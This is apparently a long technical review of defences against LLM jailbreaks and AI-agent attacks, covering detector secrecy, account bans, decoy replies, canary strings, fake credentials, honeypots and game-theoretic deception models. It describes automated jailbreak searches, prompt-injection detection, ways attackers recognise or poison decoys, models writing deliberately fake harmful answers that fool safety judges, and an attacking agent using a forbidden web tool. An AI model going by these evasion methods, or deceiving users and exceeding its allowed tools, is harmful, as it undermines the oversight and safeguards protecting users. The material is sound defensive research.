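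Waiting is even more harmful when a jailbreak becomes popular and spreads. If attackers use it 200 times on the first day and use doubles every day, they will use it 25,400 times in the first week. Hiding a little information about the defence is hardly worth that. For a jailbreak that spreads slowly and produces nothing worse than rude stories, the extra 500 uses may be acceptable, especially since a weekly release also leaves time to check the training data for planted examples. A sensible operator would patch dangerous jailbreaks at once and leave the rest for the weekly release, although attackers could then infer from a sudden fix that they had found something serious.

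Random variation makes each answer less informative. Suppose one version of a prompt gets through 50% of the time and another 60%. After 100 tries of each, the expected difference is ten successes, but chance typically shifts the difference by about seven. The attacker has to send many more prompts to be confident that the second version is better, and each one can leave an entry in the log.

To stop attackers from retrying until they succeed, the service could draw a threshold for each account once a day and use it for all of that account's prompts that day. Users would also get more consistent answers. But two colleagues who send the same request might still get different results, and the operator would struggle to explain why.

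### Action against accounts

Suspending accounts raises the penalty for a caught attack. In the two-threshold example, raising that penalty from 2 to 10 means that the service needs to be strict only 30% of the time, and its total loss falls from 7.5 to 6.5. Lisý and colleagues also calculated that the defender needs the stricter threshold less often as the penalty rises, and that a large enough penalty can make the attacker better off not attacking.

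Account action is particularly useful against probing that relies on refusals, because an attacker who needs many refusals to learn anything also produces many flags. Davies and colleagues say that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. A ban also reveals less than a refusal, because it follows a whole history of prompts and the attacker can't easily tell which of them caused it.

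All of this depends on linking an attacker's prompts to one another. The weak alarm described earlier goes off for 30% of attackers' prompts and 3% of honest users' prompts. An attacker who sends 10,000 prompts from one account sets off about 3,000 alarms, so the account is easy to spot.

If the same 10,000 prompts come from 2,000 accounts, each account sends only five. About 940 of these accounts will set off two or more alarms. Among 100,000 honest accounts that also send five prompts each, about 850 will do the same by chance. An operator who suspended every account with two or more alarms would suspend nearly as many honest accounts as attackers' accounts, and would still miss more than half of the attackers' accounts. Evidence from a session or an account can't solve this problem because each account provides so little of it.

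The operator can look for links between accounts, such as a shared payment method or a run of nearly identical prompts. The monitoring across queries that Davies and colleagues recommend could work this way. But unrelated accounts can also appear linked, since a university's students may share a network and thousands of people may paste in the same jailbreak from a forum. Such links are a reasonable basis for extra checks or human review, but too unreliable for automatic suspension. Searching for them also means holding more data about everyone.

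Making accounts harder to open would also help, because each extra account would take the attacker more time or money. But it would keep out honest users who lack a bank card or have good reasons not to identify themselves.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Most of these measures rely on keeping something secret, and people disagree about how much secrecy is wise. The argument for secrecy is that an attacker who has to discover the rules by trial and error spends more time and leaves more traces than one who can read them. Anthropic made this kind of argument when it warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around.

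The usual reply is that outsiders can find out what is kept secret. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2016 warning by Hardt and colleagues that secrecy "is not a robust solution", partly because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. It also mentions a German campaign that collected people's credit scores to work out how a secret scoring system calculated them.

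They also show that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. They define the price of opacity as

the error rate when people respond to their guess at the rule − the error rate when they respond to the real rule.

If this is positive, the organisation would do better to publish the rule.

A small misunderstanding can cause a large error. In a hypothetical example, a bank wants to lend to anyone with a true credit score of 550 or more. It knows that applicants can inflate their scores by up to 50 points, so it sets the threshold at 600. If it publishes the threshold, everyone between 550 and 599 raises their score to 600 and gets a loan, as the bank intended. If it keeps the threshold secret and applicants believe it is 590, those below 590 raise their scores only to 590, and those between 590 and 599 do nothing. The bank then rejects everyone between 550 and 599, although their guess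 was only ten points too low.

Ghalme and colleagues prove that the people in this wider range always go from acceptance to rejection. In experiments with loan data, secrecy especially harmed applicants with few social connections, who could learn from fewer other people's results. They also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, so the price of opacity can be negative.

The argument applies only in part to jailbreak detectors. A bank wants to lend to many of the people who adjust their applications, whereas an operator wants attackers to guess wrong. Wrong guesses also hurt honest users. Someone with a legitimate security question may remove the word "injection" when the detector was reacting to a quoted instruction, and get a second refusal. This is harder on a student working alone than on members of a large security team, who can ask colleagues what works.

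Secrecy also makes appeals harder. Users can't object if they don't know that a detector changed or blocked an answer, and they have little to base an appeal on if they get no reason. This hurts the defence as well as the users, because successful appeals are an easy way to collect confirmed false alarms, which the log otherwise lacks. Attackers could also appeal and learn from the result, but if a person reads each appeal, this is slow and conspicuous, and each appeal reveals only one bit of information.

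Outside testing has a similar problem. Participants in the bounty programme for an earlier two-stage system by Cunningham and colleagues sent 569,000 queries and found no jailbreak that worked in full on every target question. Experts outside the programme did find such jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. An operator who had relied on the first result would have overestimated the system. The tests by Davies and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also needed accounts that the companies would not ban. Davies and colleagues withheld some details of their method when they published, which suggests that outside scrutiny doesn't require full public disclosure.

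Operators can therefore separate the parts of a defence that people need to know about from the parts that mainly help attackers. Users need to know what the service forbids, when a detector has changed their answer, and how to appeal. Researchers and customers need error rates, including rates for groups such as security workers. Operators can keep the exact threshold, the detector's weights and the latest training examples private from everyone except vetted testers. These parts are also the easiest to replace after a leak. If a defence would fail once attackers learned its general design, keeping that design secret only delays the failure.

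## Decoy replies to suspected jailbreak attempts

Even if every refusal looks the same, attackers can see that a prompt failed and try another. A decoy reply hides the failure, so the attacker may stop searching or waste time on a useless answer. A decoy can also keep a conversation going while the defence system assesses the person's intent.

Programs that search for jailbreaks automatically should be the easiest attackers to deceive. In PAIR, for example, one model rewrites the prompts and another, the judge, classifies the replies. The search stops once the judge classifies a reply as harmful, so a harmless reply that it misclassified would end the search without a working jailbreak.

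### Faking success to end a search

*Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAct, a system that replaces refusals with decoys. ProAct leaves the protected model's reply unchanged unless a language model classifies it as a refusal. In that case, a second model receives a summary of the request, no more than five words long, and writes a decoy. Because the second model receives only the summary, it is less likely to include real instructions by accident. A third model then checks whether the decoy looks like a detailed, harmful answer. If it doesn't, the second model receives the reasons and writes another, until a decoy passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

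Many of the decoys are strings of code. The example in the writer's instructions offers help, then gives a sequence of emoji codes that supposedly contains the answer, followed by a link to a website for decoding it. Other decoys use Base64 or Morse code.

Zhao and colleagues ran four attack programs against six models, including Llama-3-8B, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, using harmful requests from four public collections. PAIR, TAP and DAGR search for a single prompt that works, while X-Teaming spreads its attack over several messages. The table shows each program's average success rate across all six models and four collections, calculated from the paper's results.

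| Attack program | Without decoys | With ProAct |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| TAP | 41.6% | 4.0% |
| DAGR | 78.2% | 20.9% |
| X-Teaming | 85.0% | 42.2% |

The paper's headline reduction of "up to 94%" comes from one of the 96 combinations behind this table, in which TAP's success rate fell from 94% to zero. The small samples may also overstate ProAct's effectiveness. With ProAct protecting GPT-OSS-20B, X-Teaming succeeded on 11% of a 100-request sample from one collection, but on 29.7% of the full collection of 3,817 requests.

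Decoys have an advantage over refusals in long conversations because one convincing decoy can end the attack, while a filter that refuses has to catch every dangerous message. Adding ProAct to a filter on GPT-4.1-mini's replies reduced X-Teaming's success rate from 8–26% to 2% or less, but reduced DAGR's only from 44–49% to 30–41%.

The test was easier than a real attack in one important way, because the defence could check its decoys with the same model it had to fool. By default, GPT-4.1-mini judged replies for the attack programs and also wrote and checked the decoys. A further test partly answers this objection. The researchers gave 100 decoys to a different judging system, which scores compliance with a harmful request from 1 to 5. The decoys averaged 4.80 when that system ran on GPT-4.1-mini and 4.52 when it ran on GPT-5, so they fooled a stronger model almost as well.

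Zhao and colleagues took the success rates from the attack programs' own reports, but a program that accepts a decoy also reports a success. They must have excluded those cases, though the paper doesn't explain how.

### Asking bait questions before deciding

In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) use decoys to find out what a user wants. Their system sorts each request into one of 13 sensitive subjects and one of six stages, such as making something or spreading it. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B then writes a bait question to go with the main model's reply. For example, someone who asks about the history of counterfeit money might get a short history and be asked if they want to hear more about printing the notes or passing them on.

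If the main reply contains usable instructions, a filter rewrites it to remove them while keeping it on topic. Another language model checks whether the user's next message reveals a harmful purpose. The system can therefore collect evidence over several messages before it blocks anyone.

Wu and colleagues score each decoy on two scales. *A* runs from 0, when the user clearly follows the bait, to 1, when the user ignores or suspects it. *F* runs from 0, when the reply is safe, to 1, when it contains complete, usable instructions. Low scores are better on both, and the researchers combine them as

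2*AF* / (*A* + *F*).

The combined score is the harmonic mean of *A* and *F*, so it stays low if either number is low. If every attacker followed a decoy that contained a full bomb recipe, *A* would be 0 and *F* would be 1, and the combined score would be 0, the best possible. An operator should therefore set a separate, strict limit on *F*.

In the researchers' test, the average score was 0.082 for *A* and 0.075 for *F*. The judge's instructions assign 0.5 to replies with specific details that nobody could act on, so the average for *F* could mean that 15% of replies contained such details or that 7.5% contained complete instructions.

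The system stopped 98.05% of attacks in a collection of multi-message jailbreaks, compared with 19.96% for GPT-4o alone. But the collection contained no harmless requests, so a system that blocked everyone would have scored 100%. Wu and colleagues call the paper "a very simple preprint" and report no large-scale measurements. Their results can't show whether bait questions separate attackers from honest users, which is the questions' main purpose.

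### Delaying and misdirecting

*HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides deception among four agents, each a language model with its own instructions. One adds a short delay and a vague reply. Another writes long, technical-sounding replies that suggest the attacker is close to success. A third checks both and adjusts the strategy as the conversation becomes more suspicious. The fourth records each message, the apparent method of attack and its likely purpose. Those records could be useful in an attack log, but the researchers don't report how accurate they are.

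The system was tested on 100 attack dialogues of three to ten messages, which used seven methods such as role-play and gradual changes of subject. The protected models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations old by late 2026. The system was compared with four defences that add protective text to the prompt.

The paper reports an average cut of 68.77% in attack success, which appears to be relative to the average of the other four defences. Compared with the best alternative for each model, the reported cuts are between 37% and 64%. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100, summed from the paper's results for each attack method. These totals differ somewhat from the paper's reported averages.

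| Protected model | HoneyTrap | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 12 | 23 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 25 |

HoneyTrap's advantage on GPT-4 is only two dialogues, which could easily be chance. When people rather than a language model scored the replies, attacks succeeded 6% of the time against HoneyTrap and 5% against Self-Reminder, which just tells the model to behave responsibly. The case for HoneyTrap therefore depends mostly on whether it wastes attackers' time.

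The paper measures this with a "mislead success rate", which was between 53% and 67%. A dialogue counts towards the rate if at least one reply scores exactly 2 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful). The rate is based on the replies' scores and does not show that anyone believed the replies. The attackers' messages came from a prepared set of dialogues, so the attackers apparently could not react to the replies.

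The measure of attackers' resources has a similar weakness. It adds up the text processed in dialogues of 5 to 20 turns, and the researchers seem to have chosen those lengths, so higher totals probably mean longer messages, not attackers who stayed longer. Deception also uses the defender's resources, since each reply takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds and the system handles about a fifth fewer requests per second. The paper doesn't establish whether attackers or the defender lose more.

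### Fooling a judge and fooling a person

Automatic judges are very poor at spotting deliberately faked harmful replies. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) told more than 80 models to answer harmful requests with replies that looked dangerous but contained deliberate flaws. One model gave instructions for making "Neuroxin-9" and "Cyanide-12", neither of which exists.

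After removing outright refusals, the researchers had eight widely used judges score the remaining replies for harm from 0 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fakes averaged 0.91, and no judge gave them an average below 0.77. Even two judges designed to distinguish a willing answer from an accurate one failed to detect the fakes. More capable models generally wrote more convincing fakes, although GPT-5's averaged only 0.15.

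Linear probes that read a model's internal activity did much better. On three models with 32 billion parameters, they flagged more than 99% of the fakes and fewer than 5% of ordinary replies. That helps the company running the model, but an attacker using a public service can't see this internal activity.

The researchers also tested fake replies as a defence against GCG, an automated attack, using 50 harmful requests. The attack quickly got replies that a judge scored as harmful, but the probe classified 96% of them as fakes. This result supports ProAct's basic idea with a different attack and a different way of producing decoys.

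Unlike these judges, people can test the answer. A programmer can run the code, and anyone can paste an emoji string into a decoder. In Gandalf, the password game, players would discover a fake password as soon as they entered it. Testing a chemical recipe takes much more money and expertise, and may be dangerous. Decoys should therefore work best on requests whose answers are hard to check.

Decoys also give attackers their own base-rate problem. Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts get real harmful answers, the rest get decoys, and the attacker's judge accepts 90% of the decoys. Only about one apparent success in 90 is real. An attacker who can test ten apparent successes has about an 11% chance of finding a real one, and testing 100 raises that chance to about 67%. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) formalizes this by including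 the number of replies an attacker can verify in its limits on attack success.

An attacker who knows about decoys could also change the search program to decode strings before judging them, continue after an apparent success, or ask the same question in several conversations and look for answers that agree. None of the three systems was tested against such an attacker, although *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) treats such tests as essential to a convincing evaluation. Attackers may also learn to recognise decoy replies, as they have with fake computer systems. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an attacking agent that recognised fake systems 97% of the time when its instructions included clues, and 19% of the time without them.

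### Harm to innocent users

If the invented service, where 9% of alarms are real, sent a decoy after every alarm, about 91% of decoys would reach innocent people, or 9,990 people a day if each sends one flagged prompt. Those people would be worse off than if the service had refused them. Our legal researcher can take a refused request elsewhere, but if she receives a system prompt that looks secure and isn't, she may install it and trust it with her clients' documents.

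The mistakes would most affect people whose work sounds dangerous. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds that harmless prompts that look malicious raise detectors' false positive rates. Using a stricter detector to trigger decoys could make this worse. In tests for *DoubtProbe* (2026), some of the defences that stopped the most attacks also flagged many harmless requests.

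In an example attack from HoneyTrap, a user asks whether politicians should be accountable, then whether anyone should investigate substance abuse among leaders, and then whether historical cases of impaired leaders offer lessons. Over these three messages, the system's estimate that the user is malicious rises from 0.09 to 0.34 to 0.55. The user later requests a defamatory article. But a history student could send the same three messages, and the system would already be preparing to mislead them by the third.

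The evidence that decoys don't affect ordinary users is weak. ProAct left two models' scores unchanged on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions such as word limits. A model has little reason to refuse such tasks, so ProAct probably never produced a decoy. Li and colleagues tested HoneyTrap on 100 ordinary dialogues and reported average helpfulness scores between 7.06 and 8.39, but they give no scores for the same models without HoneyTrap. Neither test used harmless requests that look like attacks.

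The false information in a decoy can be dangerous. Suppose a toddler has swallowed some tablets and a parent asks how many would be harmful, but the detector flags this as a question about poisoning someone. A refusal would probably lead the parent to call a doctor, but a decoy with a false dose might persuade them to wait. Decoys can also injure attackers and their neighbours, since following made-up instructions for mixing chemicals may still cause a fire or release toxic gas.

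Decoys might contain real instructions. ProAct's writer keeps revising until another model judges the answer harmful and specific, and adding true details is one way to pass. The five-word summary reduces this risk, but Zhao and colleagues don't report separately checking that the decoys were harmless. In the GCG test, the probe didn't classify 4% of the harmful-looking replies as fakes. Some of those replies may have been real, or the probe may have missed some fakes.

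If users learn that a service sometimes lies to them, they have reason to doubt its honest answers too. In the hypothetical service, 1.1% of all replies would be deliberate fakes, and the share would be much higher for security workers. Panfilov and colleagues advise against encouraging models to deceive even harmful users, partly because the models could start deceiving users on other subjects. Using a separate model to write decoys reduces that risk because the main model doesn't have to learn to lie, but it doesn't help users who can't tell which replies are fake.

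Decoys can introduce errors into the defence's own updates. Rapid response begins when a judge identifies a harmful reply, and these judges classify convincing decoys as harmful. Unless the log marks every decoy, the operator could record a blocked attack as a successful one. If the user was innocent, another model might then generate hundreds of variants of a harmless prompt, and the next detector might learn to block them all.

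### A higher threshold or a confirming step

A supporter of decoys can reply that no sensible operator would send one after every alarm. The cost rule for detection thresholds applies here too. If *h* is the extra harm that a decoy does to an innocent user compared with a refusal, and *g* the extra benefit of sending a decoy to an attacker, the service should send one only when the probability *p* that the user is an attacker satisfies

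*p* ≥ *h* / (*h* + *g*).

If misleading an innocent user does nine times as much harm (*h*) as deceiving an attacker does good (*g*), the service should send a decoy only when the probability that the user is an attacker (*p*) is at least 0.9. For the average alarm in the hypothetical service, *p* is about 0.09, so a decoy would be justified only if *g* were more than ten times *h*. If the attacker can test the answer at once, *g* may be close to zero, and even near-certainty that the user is an attacker wouldn't justify much risk to anyone else.

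The formula supports a much higher threshold for decoys than for refusals, but it needs calibrated probabilities. Raising the threshold on a raw score may achieve little, because detectors like Shire and Kim's give many harmless security prompts very high scores.

A confirming step can add new evidence. Suppose the invented service asks a bait question after each alarm, and that 90% of attackers and 10% of innocent users follow it. Then 855 attackers and 999 innocent users would follow the question, so 46% of decoys would reach attackers. If the service required users to follow two such questions and their answers were independent, the share would rise to about 89%. In practice, the answers may not be independent, because an innocent user such as a historian of counterfeiting would probably follow both questions.

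Some indirect evidence suggests that confirmation helps. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system refused only a small fraction of the traffic that its first stage had flagged. In the Gandalf calculations, waiting for a third flag protected most honest users but still exposed security workers. No study here tests how a confirming step for decoys affects harmless users, so an operator would have to run that test first.

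Waiting also gives up some of the benefit of an early decoy. Among PAIR attacks that eventually beat an input filter, Zhao and colleagues found that 12% succeeded on the first prompt and 36% by the third. A service that waited for three flags would have been too late for those attacks. (These figures leave out attacks that never succeeded, so they don't show how often waiting would matter overall.)

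The type of decoy may matter as much as the threshold. A meaningless string would annoy an innocent user but is much less likely to mislead them than a false dose or insecure code. In ProAct's tests, decoys written only in hexadecimal, a code of digits and letters, fooled the checking model 84% of the time, compared with 91% when the writer could choose any method. An operator who has confirmed that an account is running an automated search could reasonably try such strings there and give everyone else refusals.

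## Planted decoys, and changing decoys as attackers learn to recognise them

Planted decoys give cleaner evidence of an attack than the detector scores that trigger decoy replies. Our legal researcher could get a high score for legitimately writing about role-hijacking, but nobody has a good reason to log in with a false password planted in a folder.

Suppose a service runs 100,000 AI agent sessions a day, and 100 of them (0.1%) are attacks. Attackers try a planted password in 30% of those attacks, and one in 100,000 honest sessions also tries it. The password then raises about 31 alarms a day, of which 97% are real. In the earlier example, where attacks were equally rare, only about 9% of the detector's alarms were real. The password misses 70 attacks a day, so it can't replace the detector. Its advantage also depends on how rarely honest sessions try it. If one in 1,000 did, only 23% of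 its alarms would be real.

### Marker strings and secret test tasks

The simplest planted decoy for a language model is a marker string. The operator of a legal research tool could add a random string of 16 letters and digits to the tool's system prompt and have a program search every reply for it. No legitimate reply needs the string, and the model would almost never produce it by accident, so a match means that part of the system prompt has probably leaked. The check needs no training or threshold. If each customer's copy has its own string, the operator can also tell whose copy a prompt leaked on a forum came from.

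A reply can leak the instructions without containing the string, because an attacker can ask for a summary or a translation, or tell the model to leave out anything that looks random. Attackers who know the string can also cause false alarms by putting it on a web page, since an assistant that summarises the page may repeat it. The operator should therefore take the few seconds needed to change the string after any leak.

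*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses a secret key to detect prompt injections, building on a method called known-answer detection. Before the main model reads a web page, a separate checking model receives an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, and then the page itself. The checking model should return the key if the page is clean. If the key is missing, it has probably followed an instruction hidden in the page.

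Failing to return the key is weaker evidence of an attack than using a fake password, because a model can fail a simple task even when there is no injection. With ordinary checking models, the method flagged up to 10% of clean text on some tasks and missed up to 21% of injections written by optimisation programs. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the checking model to be easier to hijack, so that it would fail more reliably when a page contained an injection. They first searched for injections that hijacked the main model while the checking model still returned the key. They then trained the checking model to fail on those injections, and repeated the two steps.

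In tests on existing attacks, the detector missed at most 7% of injections and raised almost no false alarms, but Nasr and colleagues later defeated it with adaptive attacks. The method also does worse when the attacker doesn't change the task. For example, if a service asks a model whether a message is spam, a spammer can reword the message to get the wrong answer without adding any instruction that would distract the checking model.

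### Fake credentials and automatic revocation

A fake credential works only if attackers find it worth trying. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, set language-model agents to steal records from a small test service. A debug page on the service leaked a real key to the records. Ghifiardi also planted decoys elsewhere, including a backup file with a fake key and an old internal interface that led nowhere. In both sessions with decoys, the agent took the real key from the debug page and stole the records in six requests without touching a decoy. The agent probably didn't try the decoys because it already had the key it needed, though two sessions are only anecdotal evidence.

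Ghifiardi then moved the decoy to where the leak had been. A 4-billion-parameter model attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions.

| What the debug page contained | Records stolen | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Nothing (page removed) | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All the measurable prevention came from closing the leak. The fake key also let the defender identify the attacker and cut off their access, which removing the page alone could not do. In the one session without a revocation, the agent read the fake key but tried a different one that the service didn't recognise. The agent's instructions told it where to find the debug page and the records, so the test measured whether it would use the key but not whether it would have found the key on its own.

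In a separate test, an attacker logged in to a fake server, which sent an alert to the gateway in front of the real service. The gateway began refusing the attacker's requests within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the attacker held a valid key. A legitimate client on the same network completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway also rejected forged alerts and repeats of old ones. Without those checks, an attacker could cut off other customers by faking alerts about them.

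The results were more mixed when several agents attacked together. In one run, three of the five attacking agents used the fake key and lost access between 39 and 59 seconds after the service gave it out. The legitimate agent in that run saw the fake key but did not use it. In another run, five of six agents lost access, including a legitimate one. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it used the key it found on the debug page instead.

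Two legitimate agents are too few to establish a rate, and Ghifiardi used only small models. But the mistake undermines the assumption that makes planted decoys attractive, because people increasingly send AI agents to do legitimate work. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but inconclusive evidence and choosing easily reversed responses. In these tests, a revocation lasted 15 minutes and applied to one client.

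### Moving attackers to a copy of the service

Defenders can only close leaks they know about. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested decoys on web applications with vulnerabilities that the defender did not know about.

Before each attack, one AI agent reads the application's code and lists up to ten places an attacker might target. Another agent plans fake pages, fake credentials and hints that lead to them. During the attack, a router tracks each visitor. If a visitor opens a fake page, uses a fake credential or sends attack code to one of the listed places, the router sends all the visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. The copy contains a fake secret, and the system generates new fake values for every run.

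The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies had already used in intrusions. The table shows how many real applications the two attackers compromised.

| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Fixed decoy plan | Plan plus run-time responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 0 |

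On the original tasks, only 31 of ARTEX's 40 runs against the fixed plan were valid, mainly because ARTEX used a forbidden web tool in seven of the other nine. With 31 runs, the true rate of compromise could still be as high as 11%. The new tasks are a better test of the plan because Roh and colleagues developed it using the original 40 tasks.

Many of ARTEX's attacks still worked, but on the copy. Against the fixed plan, it broke into the copy on 14 of the original tasks and 12 of the new ones. The danger is therefore that an attack succeeds before the router identifies the attacker. On the original tasks, the router identified ARTEX quickly, after a median of six requests and 27 seconds.

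Decoys were only partly responsible for this. In 17 of the 31 valid runs, the router identified ARTEX because it sent attack code to a place on the list, which is closer to what an ordinary detector does. In the other 14, the router identified it through fake pages and other decoys. Roh and colleagues also didn't test a router that simply blocked the attackers it identified, which might have protected the applications just as well. Unlike blocking, the copy keeps attackers working and may give them false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against decoys.

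The responder in the last column is a language model that adds new decoys to the copy during the attack. It brought no statistically significant improvement, and the fall from five compromises to one could be chance. The experiment also can't isolate the responder's contribution, because the same configuration included extra rules for identifying attackers sooner and a guard that watched for the real secret leaving the application. The responder starts only after the attacker has moved to the copy, when it can do little more to protect the real application. It cost nearly $2 per attack, almost as much as planning the fixed decoys for a whole application.

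There is little evidence on how often the router sends innocent visitors to the copy. In 117 runs, it never sent a program that followed links through the applications there, but the program didn't log in, search or upload files as customers do. The router also never moves a visitor back, so if it sent our legal researcher to the copy by mistake, she could spend an afternoon saving documents to a temporary system.

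### How attackers recognise a decoy

Fake computers and services, known as honeypots, have a long record of being detected. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), a review of honeypots and language models, lists the usual signs that a system is a honeypot. It may run several databases on what is presented as a small household device, or have a file system that looks unused. Many operators also leave free honeypot software on its default settings. In one study the review cites, 20 simple signatures of default responses were enough to find more than 19,000 honeypots on the internet.

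Language-model agents can use the same signs. The recognition rates of 97% and 19% that *Say Shibboleth* cites come from *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026). *Rouxii* tested an attacking agent with three different language models against 11 arrangements of services, and repeated the whole set 12 times. The agent correctly identified 189 of 1,008 honeypot services without clues, and 979 with clues in its prompt. It had the same tools and collected almost the same evidence in both cases, so the clues explain the higher rate.

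The clues, however, included the known signs of the honeypots in the test and a rule for classifying them, so the 97% is mostly evidence that a model can apply a list someone else compiled. The agent wrongly called a real service a honeypot just 0.7% of the time, but the only real service was SSH, a common system for remote login. The industrial honeypots had no real counterparts in the test, so an agent that called every industrial service fake would have scored perfectly on them.

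Without clues, the models' success depended heavily on the service. The three models together recognised the fake SSH server in 98 of 144 cases, and one of them recognised it every time. None recognised the fake version of Modbus, an industrial protocol, in any of 216 cases. The models probably know more about SSH than about Modbus from their training data. They noticed signs such as a server that accepted nonsensical usernames and a service that gave the same answer to every request.

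An operator who installs standard honeypot software unchanged should therefore assume that a well-prepared agent will recognise it. A published list is less useful against a decoy a company makes itself, such as a fake password in one of its own files, but attackers can still test such a decoy for consistency. In Roh and colleagues' experiments, ARTEX came to distrust a debug page that always returned the same secret and reported success even when asked to connect to a closed port.

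An attacker that recognises one decoy may still be fooled by others. In ten runs, ARTEX identified something as a decoy or a trap in its report, but in five of those it still reported another planted value as genuine. In one case, it tried a planted administrator password, found that it didn't work and called it a decoy. It then reported a fake key from the same file as real. Opus 4.8 was harder to fool and never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

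### Feeding false behaviour to a decoy

Attackers who recognise a decoy can tamper with it or disable it, as well as avoid it. Cordeiro and colleagues found that a honeypot imitating a fuel-tank monitor let anyone change the station name in its later reports, so an attacker could corrupt the data other visitors received. They also made another honeypot stop answering while simple checks still showed it as running. Its log recorded nothing, so an operator could have mistaken the failure for a lack of attacks.

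An attacker who recognises a decoy, such as a fake folder of customer records, can also use it to mislead the defenders. They could attack it with old, well-known methods while using a new method on the real service, and the defenders might study the wrong attack. They could also fill the decoy's log with prompts in the style of an innocent group. This is another way to poison a detector if the operator automatically trains it on that log.

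The most direct way to abuse a decoy is to make innocent people touch it. An attacker could post a planted password on a forum, or hide an instruction on a web page that tells a visitor's AI assistant to try the password. The alarm would then flag the victim, and automatic revocation would lock them out. Giving each place or session its own fake password helps, because if a password planted in one customer's session turns up in 50 others, somebody has probably spread it.

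Operators can also give more weight to behaviour that is hard to fake. *Say Shibboleth* describes honeypots designed to identify which language model is behind an attack. Some prompt the attacking agent to name its model, and others require it to write something, such as a record of a proposed change, to get what it wants. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became useless, but the writing still helped to identify the models. An attacker could disguise the writing too, with more effort.

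Entries from planted decoys need a label in the attack log, as decoy replies do, because the attacker may have known the target was fake. Before training on these entries, an operator should look for the same behaviour in attacks on real parts of the service.

### How the share of decoys affects attackers' beliefs

An attacker who can't recognise individual decoys may still know that they exist. *A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) modelled this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and the other sees only a signal. The defender knows which systems are decoys and chooses how each one looks. It can disguise a decoy as a real system or a real system as a decoy. The attacker sees only how the system looks, forms a belief about whether it is real, and then attacks, withdraws or uses resources to test it first.

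If every system looks the same, its appearance tells the attacker nothing. The attacker's belief that a given system is a decoy then equals *h*, the share of decoys in the network. If a successful attack on a real system is worth *G* and an attack on a decoy costs *L*, attacking pays when

(1 − *h*)*G* > *hL*, or *h* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

In *Deception by Design*, Pawlick and Zhu (2015) worked through an example based on Carroll and Grosu's model, with *G* at 15 and *L* at 22. The attacker gives up once decoys exceed 15/37 of the network, or about 40.5%, so increasing decoys from 40% to 41% of the network makes the attacker switch from attacking everything to attacking nothing.

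Pawlick and Zhu then gave the attacker an imperfect test. It shows a warning sign for 80% of disguised decoys, but also for 50% of real systems. When a system shows no sign, Bayes' rule gives the attacker's new belief that it is a decoy:

0.2*h* / (0.2*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*)).

If half the systems in a network are decoys, an attacker who sees no warning sign puts the chance that a system is a decoy at about 29%, so attacking is worthwhile. After a warning sign, the estimate is about 62%, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. The table applies the same calculation to other shares of decoys, assuming that the defender makes every system look real.

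| Share of decoys | Attacker without a test | Attacker with the imperfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | Attacks everything | Attacks everything |
| 30% to 40% | Attacks everything | Attacks only systems without a warning sign |
| 41% to 63% | Attacks nothing | Attacks only systems without a warning sign |
| Above 63% | Attacks nothing | Attacks nothing |

A defender whose attackers learn to test for decoys may therefore need many more decoys to keep the same protection. But when between 30% and 40% of systems are decoys, the test helps the defender as well as the attacker, because it wrongly flags half of the real systems as decoys and the attacker leaves those alone. Pawlick and Zhu found the same benefit in roughly the same range. They also found that at intermediate shares of decoys there may be no equilibrium in which each side always makes the same choice, so a real defender might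 vary its disguises in ways not covered by the table.

No company will make 40% of its documents fake, but the threshold depends on the attacker's gains and losses. If an attacker loses ten times as much by using a fake password as they gain by using a real one, perhaps because the service bans an account that was hard to get, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. Where accounts are free, the attacker's loss *L* is close to zero, and almost no share of decoys is high enough to deter anyone.

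Deterring attackers also conflicts with learning from them. An attacker who withdraws touches no decoys and leaves nothing in the log. An operator who wants to collect new attacks should keep the share of decoys well below the threshold at which attackers withdraw, while one who mainly wants to deter attacks should go above it.

### Telling attackers that decoys exist

Attackers' beliefs can change even if the number of decoys doesn't. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses an experiment in which 123 professional security testers spent a day attacking a simulated company network. The network had 50 real computers, and for about half of the participants the researchers added 50 decoys that responded to scans much like real computers but could not be broken into.

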